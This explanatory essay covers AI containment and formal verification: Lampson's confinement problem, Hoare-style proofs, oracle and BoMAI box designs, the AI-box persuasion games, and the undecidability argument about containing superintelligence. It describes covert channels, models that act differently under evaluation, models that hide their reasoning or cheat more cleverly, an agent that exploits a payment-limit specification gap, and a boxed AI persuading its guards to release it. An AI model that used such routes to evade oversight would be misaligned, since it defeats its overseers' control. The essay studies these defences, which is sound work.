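# Containment and formal verification as ways to use powerful AI without trusting it

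## What containment and formal verification are

Containment and formal verification are two ways to get useful work from an AI system without relying on its good intentions. Containment, also called boxing, limits the channels through which the system can affect or learn about the outside world. Formal verification uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Computer scientists developed both ideas decades before any AI system was powerful enough to need containment.

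Containment and formal verification address the question of how to use a powerful AI system when nobody can confirm its goals. Suppose a company runs such a system, and it is better than the company's own staff at writing software or moving money. The company can trust the system, which means relying on its dispositions to behave well. Or it can rely on something that somebody has checked, such as a spending limit, which works the same way whatever the system's dispositions are. Engineers in other fields have long relied on checked devices. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) give the examples of nuclear reactor control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails, and relief valves, which open at a set pressure regardless of why the pressure rose.

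Trusting an AI would be less risky if developers could test for good dispositions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because its output so often mentioned that it was being tested.

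Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this difficulty mathematically. Suppose one system always complies with its instructions, and another complies whenever some signal in its input suggests a test. Under a finite set of tests that carry the signal, both systems produce the same distribution of results, so no statistic computed from those results can distinguish them. The theorem assumes that the system can detect such a signal and that evaluators look only at behaviour. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when there were explicit signs of evaluation and to diverge when there were none. This shows that such a model can exist, but not how common such models are.

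OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and that OpenAI paused access. Reading a model's written reasoning may not solve this problem. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a claim by unnamed sources of the news site Axios that some unreleased models have shown signs of concealing their reasoning, but the claim is second-hand and hard to weigh. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human ratings, is a stronger source. His view, given in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), is that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can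 yet rely on any of the available fixes.

### The confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the basic difficulty of containment in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data, for example to compute the customer's tax. If the service computes the tax wrongly, the customer at least has the wrong answer as evidence, but the customer will generally notice nothing if the service passes their income to its owner. Lampson asked how to let the service do its job while making such a leak impossible.

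The service can leak the income figure directly by storing it and returning it the next time its owner calls, or by writing it to a file in the owner's directory. It can also use things that people don't usually think of as messages. The owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode a few digits of the income in the amount charged. Many operating systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so the service can signal one bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed. A second program reads the bit by trying to open the file for writing. The service can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use while a cooperating program measures how the machine's speed changes. Lampson calls this last kind of path a covert channel. Side channel is the wider term for any unintended path for information, such as timing or power use.

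Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would certainly stop the leaks, but Lampson dismisses this rule as "quite impractical", since even reading from a disk involves the operating system. The workable rule lets a confined program call others if they too are confined or if the customer trusts them. The core of the operating system cannot itself be confined, so the customer has to trust it. To deserve that trust, it must block every channel, and Lampson concedes that there is probably no rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. I know of no later method that does this, so containment still depends on somebody thinking of every channel.

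To block leaks through the service's effect on the machine's speed, the operating system may have to slow the service down or generate unnecessary disk traffic. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage but cap its rate. Whether a cap is low enough depends on what information is being confined. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a little over four minutes, while a terabyte of data would take about 250,000 years.

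Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program without assuming anything about its author's motives, which makes the idea attractive for AI. Confinement guarantees that the program cannot leak information, but it may also stop the program from working. In *Verification / Security / Containment*, Kumar (2019) describes the AI version as an agent inside a secure box with restricted input and output. He recommends it for experiments on early systems and as a fallback, and calls it "not a complete solution to control". Unlike Lampson's customer, the overseers of an AI system also worry about how its answers may affect the people who read them, and they cannot block the answers without making the system useless.

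### Precondition, program, postcondition

Formal verification starts with a way to write down what a program should do. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the statement P is true before the program Q runs, then the statement R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and R is now called the postcondition.

Hoare's example divides a whole number x by a whole number y by repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes 17, 12, 7, 2 while q goes 0, 1, 2, 3, and the program stops. The postcondition has two parts, x = r + y × q and r < y. The equation holds at the start, when r = x and q = 0, and each pass keeps it true because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q. The inequality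 holds at the end because the loop stops only when r < y. This proof covers every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody has tested.

If y is 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. The theorem is still true, because P{Q}R describes only what holds if the program finishes. Hoare called the property a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness.

Proofs about real software have far more steps than a person can reliably follow, so a program checks them. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Its developers write in *What the Proofs Assume* that humans are good at creating proofs and computers are very good at checking them. The author of a proof therefore need not be honest or even competent, as long as the checker works and the theorem is the one people wanted.

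### A payment limit that holds and fails

Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay bills through a small routine. The routine takes a whole number of pounds, a, and converts it to pence. It pays £a if 100 × a is at most 10,000, and otherwise refuses. The precondition is that a is a non-negative whole number. The postcondition is that no more than £100 leaves the account during the call. The proof has two cases. If the routine refuses, nothing leaves. If it pays, then 100 × a ≤ 10,000, so a ≤ 100.

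The agent calls the routine 1,000 times, moving £100 each time, so £100,000 leaves the account. Every call meets the postcondition, and the proof is sound. The bank wanted to limit its losses but specified only a limit per call. Kumar calls this a specification gap, the difference between what people want a system to do and the formal statement of it. The bank can narrow the gap by having the routine keep a running total and proving a limit of £500 a day. An agent can still move £1,000 in a few minutes without violating the specification, by paying £500 just before midnight and £500 just after.

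A second gap lies between the mathematical model of a program and the machine that runs it. The proof above used ordinary arithmetic, in which numbers have no upper limit. Many programs store a whole number in 32 bits and wrap round to zero after 4,294,967,295. Such a program stores a request for £42,949,673, which is 4,294,967,300 pence, as 4. Because 4 is less than 10,000, the routine pays out nearly £43 million. Hoare listed wrap-around among the possible conventions for overflow and warned that a proved property may not hold on a machine that doesn't satisfy the axiom behind the proof.

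The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. For the payment routine, it includes the specification, the model of arithmetic, the hardware, the proof checker, and the assumption that the agent has no other way to move money. In computer security, a component is "trusted" if the guarantee fails when the component fails. The term does not imply that the component deserves confidence.

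Researchers can make the trusted base much smaller. Kumar reports that his colleagues had replaced trust in the compiler and the processor, among other things, with proof. The still trusted components included an external memory device, the tools that turn a circuit design into hardware, and the formal requirements themselves. But some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world always remains, as seL4's developers put it, and engineers have to validate it by other means.

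A verified system can still fail in its base, so it helps to write down what the base contains. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents write all the code and all the proofs, and every product carries a "trust manifest" of what remains unproved, such as the code that reads input files and the code that prints the verdict. In a version of one checker deliberately altered to swap the calls that report success and failure, the proof still went through, and the program printed "verified" for everything it rejected. The project also found faults in three existing proof checkers and in five solvers, the search programs on which many verification tools depend. Once a specification has been reviewed, the agents that write the code may not edit it. But reviewers can approve a wrong specification, as Philipp acknowledges, and this process would not have caught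 the problem with the bank's £100 limit.

### Tests, probability bounds and proofs

The wrap-around fault also shows the difference between three kinds of evidence that people often call a "guarantee". A test result covers only the cases somebody tried. Only 9,903 of the roughly 4.3 billion amounts that fit in 32 bits trigger the fault, so a tester who tries 10,000 amounts at random has about a 98% chance of missing it.

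A probability bound also covers untested amounts, but it assumes they are drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If all 10,000 random amounts pass, a statistician can infer with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 amounts drawn this way would fail. The inference is correct, but it gives no protection against an agent that searches for a bad amount and then uses it every time, because the agent does not draw amounts at random. Any failure rate measured on a model that behaves differently under test has the same problem.

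A proof covers every case that its model contains. The developers of seL4 claim that verification can prove the absence of bugs, whereas testing can only reveal their presence. If the bank's programmers had used the machine's actual arithmetic in their model, their proof attempt would have failed at the step from 100 × a ≤ 10,000 to a ≤ 100, and they would have found the fault before the agent did.

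### Where a guarantee can sit

A guarantee can cover the controls around an AI system, the system itself, or its outputs. The bank could use any of these. Its payment routine is a control around the agent and limits each payment, whatever the agent requests. Moon and Varshney's proof uses this arrangement. It treats the AI as a source of arbitrary requests and covers every request allowed by the action interface, the fixed list of actions open to the agent. The proof doesn't depend on the AI's training or aims, but it holds only if all the AI's effects on the outside world pass through that interface.

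A guarantee inside the system would be a proof about the neural network itself, for example that no input in a given range can make it request more than £100. Such a proof has to deal with the network's learned numbers, which no programmer wrote and which have no line-by-line explanation. Moon and Varshney hold that methods acting on the AI itself, such as safety training and monitoring its reasoning, give statistical assurance at best. Their comparison leaves out mathematical proofs about networks, so it doesn't show how far those can go.

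The bank could also ignore how the agent works and check its output. The agent submits a list of 1,000 proposed payments, and a short program adds them up before any money moves. This check is simple even though choosing the payments may take great skill. For harder claims, the AI system can supply a proof certificate, which is evidence that is much easier to check than to find. When a solver reports that no attack path exists in a network, there is no path to inspect, so Philipp's project accepts the report only with a certificate that a small verified checker has approved.

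The nine cases below start with boxes and boundaries around an AI system, then cover proofs about the neural network inside it, and end with checks on the plans and answers it produces. The last group includes Guaranteed Safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which would check plans against a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect the outside world.

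## A sealed oracle that only answers questions

The simplest way to confine a powerful AI system is to let it answer questions and do nothing else. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call such a system an oracle. A company could ask an oracle where its software is vulnerable and have its own staff, not the oracle, make the repairs. But they warn in the abstract that "even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges".

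*Oracle AI*, an online encyclopedia entry, records an objection to thinking of an oracle as a very good reference book with no aims of its own. For every correct answer there are many wrong ones, so a system that reliably gives correct answers must have some process for selecting them, and that process has a goal. If the goal is a high score, anything that raises the score serves it, including more control over the people who do the scoring.

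In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divides boxing into physical and informational containment. Physical containment keeps the system from acting on the world directly, for example by cutting it off from networks and machinery. Informational containment restricts the information that leaves the system, which for an oracle means its answers.

### The leakproof box

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explored what complete containment would involve. Researchers would create the AI inside a virtual world whose laws prevent actions inside it from affecting anything outside. They would watch the AI for as long as they liked and release it only if it turned out to be benign. Chalmers called this ideal the "leakproof singularity", where "singularity" means a process in which machines design ever more intelligent machines.

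He then rejected the ideal as "impossible, or at least pointless". A system is useful only if it affects people, so somebody must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out of the virtual world. The observers would presumably also keep some way to give the system more access, because many of the benefits depend on access. A system that can influence the observers therefore has an indirect way out.

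An oracle that designs medicines is perfectly contained if nobody reads its designs, but then no patient benefits. A chemist who reads one may synthesise the compound, publish it, or ask her employer to give the oracle a laboratory. The oracle would cause each of these events through her, even though its only output is text on a screen.

The chemist would be harder to influence if the oracle knew nothing about people. Chalmers therefore argued that a leakproof design must also stop information from leaking in. Its designers could not talk to the system or give it human texts, and would even have to remove quirks of the simulation that hint at a designer. A blogger's report of an earlier talk by Chalmers, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), lists "no external input" among the rules. An oracle built this way could hardly design medicines, since it would know nothing about human bodies. Developers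 of today's language models break this rule by training them on vast amounts of human writing.

Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wants to leave its virtual world almost certainly will. By superintelligence he meant a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He was more hopeful about the first systems of roughly human level, which he thought people could observe for a while without giving them control. His conclusion about superintelligence assumes that some message would lead the observers to open the box, and that a clever enough system could find it. He cited only a set of role-playing games as evidence for this.

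### The AI-box games

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, designed the AI box games around the claim that "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". One person plays an AI in a box, another plays a guard who can release it, and they talk by text. The guard must keep talking for an agreed minimum time, and a release counts only if it is voluntary. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player may not use real bribes or threats, and a guard who holds out for two hours wins.

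*AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, counts five games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin. They persuaded guards to release them in many of the games, but not all. Yudkowsky's guards had approached him and had to listen for at least two hours, while Corwin approached his guards and set no time limit. Yudkowsky has not published the transcripts of his games.

Five games are too few to estimate a success rate well, even if Yudkowsky had won all of them. A player who wins 55 per cent of games on average has about a one-in-twenty chance of winning five in a row. The guards were not a random sample either, and without transcripts nobody can check how hard they tried. Yudkowsky's post *Shut up and do the impossible* quotes a sceptic who could not see why a guard with $10 at stake would take the AI player seriously, and who suspected that the tests might be fake. Later players have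 also reported wins, including Tuxedage in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, but winners have more reason to write about their games than losers do.

The games could also overstate the risk, because a guard in a game knows that no dangerous system will get out and so has less reason to hold firm than a guard at a real laboratory. They could understate it because the AI player is a human with only a few hours. The games do show that some people, under some conditions, open the box after only a text conversation. That is enough to reject a safety plan that assumes no guard ever would, but not to estimate how often a real guard would.

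### Rewarding only unread answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case so that they don't have to estimate how persuadable people are. In their model, the oracle chooses one output from a set, and at least one output, e, leads to its release. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximises reward will choose e. Their first fix makes e worthless to the oracle, and their second removes e from the set.

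Operators could make e worthless by switching the oracle off before anyone reads the answer, but then the oracle would have no incentive to answer correctly either. The "counterfactual oracle" solves this problem with a lottery. Suppose a bank wants to know a company's profit next quarter.

1. The oracle outputs a number, o.
2. A random device decides whether to erase the answer, say with a probability of 1 in 100.
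3. If the device does not erase it, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then does the bank read o.
4. If the device erases it, nobody ever reads o. An automatic scorer waits for the true profit, F, and gives the oracle a reward that is higher the closer o was to F.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 when the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning its average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Its average is −Var(F) − (m − o)², where Var(F) is the variance of F and m is its expected value, so the best choice is o = m. Because I is 0 whenever anyone reads the answer, m must be the expected profit given that nobody has read o. The oracle cannot raise its score by influencing readers, since its answer is scored only when nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal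 Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with a causal diagram, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit of between 0 and 25. If people saw it, investors and consumers reacted, and the profit became 70 per cent of the fixed figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. For example, if a company's fixed profit is 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the actual profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

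An ordinary oracle, scored on its published answers, would do best by predicting 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be perfectly accurate, but only because the oracle made it. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, but it gives investors a figure that is wrong by 1.8.

Whether this error matters depends on the question. Someone who asks how many people an epidemic will kill wants to know what happens if nobody acts on a warning, and hopes to make the prediction false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions. Investors, however, want to know what will happen after they read the forecast, and a counterfactual oracle does not tell them that.

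The scorer also needs something to measure. Answers about whether a medical treatment works will be useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever the device erases an answer, and passes the result to the scorer. An open-ended request for a new treatment is even harder to score, since the scorer would have to make and test a design that no human may read. The oracle also gets few scores. If the device erases one answer in 100, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores.

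The operators also lose the erased answers. Replacing them by asking a second oracle the same question would undermine the design, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, and that answer's influence on readers would affect the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model the oracle uses to work out its answer. The operators then lose no answers, but they have to trust that the model is accurate.

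For the original design, the trusted base includes the random device, the shutdown and the scorer, all of which engineers can inspect. It also includes an assumption about the system's dispositions, namely that it maximises only this reward. If that assumption is false, the design offers no protection, because people still read answers of any length. Training a neural network with this reward does not guarantee that the network will pursue it, since some other aim might score equally well during training.

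### Choosing from a fixed list

The "low-bandwidth oracle" lets people read only answers from a list. Its operators write the list and leave out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". An answer from a list of N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit and an answer from a list of 1,024 options carries at most 10. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and keeping every answer shorter than that.

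As with Lampson's cap on leakage, small amounts add up. An answer chosen from 1,024 options carries 10 bits, so one hundred such answers carry 1,000 bits. At eight bits per character, that is 125 characters, enough for a sentence or two. If the operators believe that a message needs at least 200 bits to be dangerous, the oracle reaches that threshold with its twentieth answer. The 200-bit figure would itself be a guess, since nobody knows how to measure the length of the shortest dangerous message.

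Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to be episodic, so the oracle maximises only the reward for its next answer and has no incentive to spread a message over 100 answers. But a short planning horizon is again a disposition, which operators can't check by counting, as they can the length of a list. If the system does plan ahead, their only remaining protection is the limit on the total number of bits it can send.

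Splitting the question between two oracles does not avoid the limit. Suppose the operators are confident that 5 bits are safe but want one of 1,024 answers. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each oracle chooses from only 32 options, but the combined answer is still one of 1,024, and it can be dangerous even if each half is harmless on its own. If the operators can score the oracles only after reading both halves, both oracles gain from jointly producing a message that leads to their release.

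The arrangement is safe if the operators can check the first half of the answer on its own, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. For example, if an engineer is looking for one faulty part among 1,024, the first oracle can name a block of 32 parts, and the engineer can test whether the fault is in that block. The arrangement doesn't work for finding the code to a lock, because the operators can't check half a code by trying it on the lock.

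People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can be self-fulfilling. If the oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up the price. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. They also suggest a way to score answers whose quality is hard to judge. For example, to find the most promising of several research projects, a funder pays for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

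The oracle could still be very valuable within these limits. For example, a 10-bit answer is enough to identify which of 1,024 compounds cures a disease. But somebody has to think of the 1,024 compounds first and be confident that making any of them is safe, so the design is much better suited to choosing among existing options than to inventing new ones. A page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 bits, or 2,400 answers of 10 bits each. Operators who need longer answers could instead ask only questions with a single provable answer, which leaves the oracle no choice about what to say.

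The list also protects only against release. If an engineer asks whether a bridge is sound and the oracle wrongly answers "yes", people can still die even though the answer contains only a single bit.

### A room that ends the episode

Both designs assume an oracle that already maximises the right reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) studies a system that has to learn how the world works and what determines its reward. The system is called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, and is "myopic" because it maximises only the reward for the current episode.

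BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends and BoMAI receives zero reward for any remaining steps before the door opens. The computer runs a formally verified operating system and has no connection to the outside.

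Cohen and colleagues also sketch how to build the room. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers. A Faraday cage around the outside blocks radio waves. If sensors detect a pressure rise in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the risk to the operator much smaller than a coal miner's, and the cost well within a large company's budget.

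BoMAI's text can affect the outside world only after the operator has left the room. By then BoMAI has received all its reward for that episode, so gaining power in the outside world cannot increase that reward. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI can earn reward for answers that somebody reads, so the operator can ask for open-ended work such as a research proposal.

This argument describes the true situation, but a learning system acts on its own model of it. BoMAI has to work out where its reward comes from. The reward could be the number the operator enters, or it could be the number stored in a certain memory cell. Both hypotheses fit all the evidence as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Under the second, BoMAI could gain by getting the operator to set off outside events that later change the cell.

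Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising memory use. BoMAI considers many world models, and each starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells the model needs during an episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. A model in which the reward depends on outside events has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than treating that world as frozen until the door opens.

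A world model is "benign" if its modelled reward does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. According to the main safety theorem, designers can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty severe enough.

The proof combines two results and an assumption. With probability 1, BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes as accurate as required. With a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0, it eventually needs no more memory than a perfectly accurate model does. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than that, so when both results hold, the chosen model is eventually benign. A companion theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses the actions in some episodes. The probability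 that the mentor chooses the actions in an episode shrinks towards zero.

The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection and found that successful agents tended to use wider neural networks for larger tasks. They do not claim this is conclusive. The agents' programmers chose those widths, and for two tasks of the same size the networks had 400 and 1,600 units. Cohen and colleagues propose a better test, which would compare an environment with a larger one that strictly contains it.

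Another assumption is that the true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers. To satisfy this assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody can build it. The safety argument also requires that the room lets no information out and that nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even if BoMAI could be built, there would be no proof about its early episodes, because the theorem does not specify when the benign models take over. A harsher memory penalty could delay that moment, because it favours crude models that need little memory, and BoMAI would then need more evidence before it settled on an accurate one. Cohen and colleagues expect, informally, that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its reward long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic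 Information Theory* (2021), a later paper on the same design, still offers only informal claims about this period. Their expectation looks doubtful for a language model, which learns a great deal about the outside world from its training text before anyone puts it in a room.

The room also limits how useful BoMAI's answers can be. The operator has to give the reward before leaving, without consulting colleagues outside or trying the answer out. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to give a convincing answer, and a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues do not regard this kind of deception as dangerous, because people can discover the fault later and try again. In the next episode, a team of operators could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its proposal. That could work well for a mathematical argument, which experts can examine for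 as long as they like before anyone relies on it, but it would work less well for a medicine whose side effects appear only years after patients take it.

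## The theorem that superintelligence cannot be contained

The operators of a sealed AI system eventually have to decide whether to act on its output or give it more access. That decision would be much easier with a program that could read any AI system's code and correctly report whether running it would harm people. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that nobody can write such a program. The central proof is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the title.

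### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, as Hoare's division program does when it divides by 0. The halting problem is to write one program that takes any program and any input and correctly determines whether that program would finish on that input. Running the program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still running after a year might finish later or never.

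It can be very hard to tell whether even a short program will ever stop. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It will run forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and mathematicians have worked on that conjecture for more than 250 years without settling it.

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved independently in the 1930s that no program solves the halting problem. Suppose somebody had written a program Halts(p, x) that always answers correctly whether program p finishes on input x. A program's text is just data, so p can also be its own input. A programmer could then write this:

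```
Contrary(p):
    if Halts(p, p): loop forever
    otherwise: stop
```

When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

### From halting to harm

In Alfonseca and colleagues' model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and its output affects the world. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it if Harm returns FALSE. Containment in this sense means stopping every harmful run and allowing every harmless one, so a switch that blocks everything would not qualify.

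The proof shows that anyone who had Harm could solve the halting problem. Let T be any program and I any input:

```
1   HaltHarm(T, I):
2       run T on I
3       HarmHumans()

4   Halts(T, I):
5       return Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I))
```

Line 2 runs T in isolation, where it cannot hurt anybody. If T never finishes, the program stays on line 2 forever and causes no harm. If T finishes, the program calls HarmHumans on line 3, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T finishes on I.

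Line 5 calls Harm on HaltHarm without running HaltHarm. If Harm gave the correct answer for every program, Halts would give the correct answer for every T and I, which Turing and Church proved impossible. So Harm cannot exist. Control cannot exist either, because anyone could work out Harm's answer by checking whether Control allowed the program to run.

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that Harm would have to simulate R. Their proof does not need this claim, which is false for many programs. Hoare, for example, proved his division program correct without running it.

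Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, generalizes this result. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. The proof is almost the same. For example, replacing line 3 with a command that sends an email shows that nobody can always tell whether a program will ever send one. Another example from Alfonseca and colleagues is whether a password checker accepts only one password.

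Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can determine by counting them. A checker can also always determine whether a program contains a payment command, but not always whether the program will ever reach it.

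### What the theorem leaves open

Every proposed harm-checker therefore gives a wrong answer, or no answer, for at least one program and input, but any particular AI system may still be possible to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues try to extend the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate any computation, that D can be any input, and that R's language includes the command HarmHumans. This step is weaker than the theorem, because a system that can simulate any computation may not be able to take every action. For example, a program could simulate whatever computation D describes, throw away the result and never use HarmHumans. It would satisfy the assumption, but anyone who read it could see that it was harmless.

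The theorem also permits a checker that refuses whatever it cannot prove safe:

```
CautiousControl(R, D, proof):
    if the verifier accepts the proof that R is harmless on D: allow
    otherwise: refuse
```

Checking a finite proof always finishes, and the checker accepts no harmful program as long as the trusted base is sound. It also refuses some harmless programs, such as HaltHarm with the Goldbach search as T, if the conjecture is true but unproved. Refusing that program is no loss, because nobody needs a program whose last line harms people.

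*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, called containment impossible "in principle". The 2021 version limits the claim to "total containment" and adds that, at best, people will have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But the theorem does not force a checker to allow harmful programs, since the cautious checker errs only by refusing harmless ones.

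Builders can reduce those refusals by writing programs that are easy to prove safe. Steve Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* (2023) with the physicist Max Tegmark, made this argument in 2024 in reply to a critique by Andrew Dickson. He wrote that he and Tegmark want to design systems for verification, so they don't need to verify general software, which people often say the halting problem makes impossible. Similarly, an engineer who designs a bridge so that she can calculate its strength doesn't need a method for deciding whether any possible heap of steel would stand.

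Alfonseca and colleagues reject this approach for superintelligence. They accept that verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that a superintelligent machine would use a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because people can also use such a language to write programs that are easy to verify. Their point about input is stronger, because some proofs need a model of the world. A payment limit holds whatever the agent has read, but proving that a new medicine will harm nobody requires a model of human bodies, and Dickson doubts that anyone can formalise biology well enough for this.

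It is also unclear how to design a very capable AI so that its properties can be proved, since today's systems are neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro would use neural networks only for learning. Other tools, or the AI itself, would then extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, but they worry that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can rewrite its own knowledge, and some researchers would consider that too late.

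### Systems built to halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops the same reply in more detail. Builders start with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. They can make infinitely many systems this way, all with the property.

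They also require every system to halt, because nobody can judge an output that never arrives. A basic neural network meets this requirement, since it does a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops. If its input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L inputs, so the question is decidable. But for a text of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each, there are about 10^2408 inputs, too many for anyone to test.

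Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A "judge" program examines each output and replaces any that it rejects with a default output that it accepts. The judge has then accepted every output that leaves the system, however the network works. The filter takes extra computing time and makes the system less accurate whenever the default replaces a useful answer. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty. They acknowledge that halting makes alignment decidable without making a system aligned. With a bad judge, the same filter would guarantee bad outputs.

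The guarantee can disappear when a programmer puts the model in a loop to make an agent that acts, reads the result and acts again. The loop may never end, and the judge has approved only single outputs. The bank's £100 limit on single payments had a similar gap. A counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps ensures that it halts. If line 2 of HaltHarm can run T for at most a million steps, anyone can find out whether the program reaches line 3 by running T for that many steps. But the counter also stops an agent that needs one more step to finish useful work.

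Gumbau Mezquita answers that these restrictions only move the difficulty. He concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether a single fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long. But he proves that no algorithm can certify safety across all finite hardware configurations, or decide in general whether a safe system will remain safe after it rewrites its own code.

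These results are again about arbitrary systems, so builders can refuse to run a new version until it comes with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita correctly points out that the system then has to stop and wait after every change, and that it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker. He also claims that a check that finishes can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour. This is true of tests but not of proofs, since even a proof as short as Hoare's covers infinitely many inputs.

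### How much a cautious checker refuses

The theorem gives no estimate of how many useful programs a cautious checker would reject, which depends on which programs people submit and how they write them. Linux's eBPF system provides some practical evidence. It lets developers run their own small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but only after a verifier has proved each program safe.

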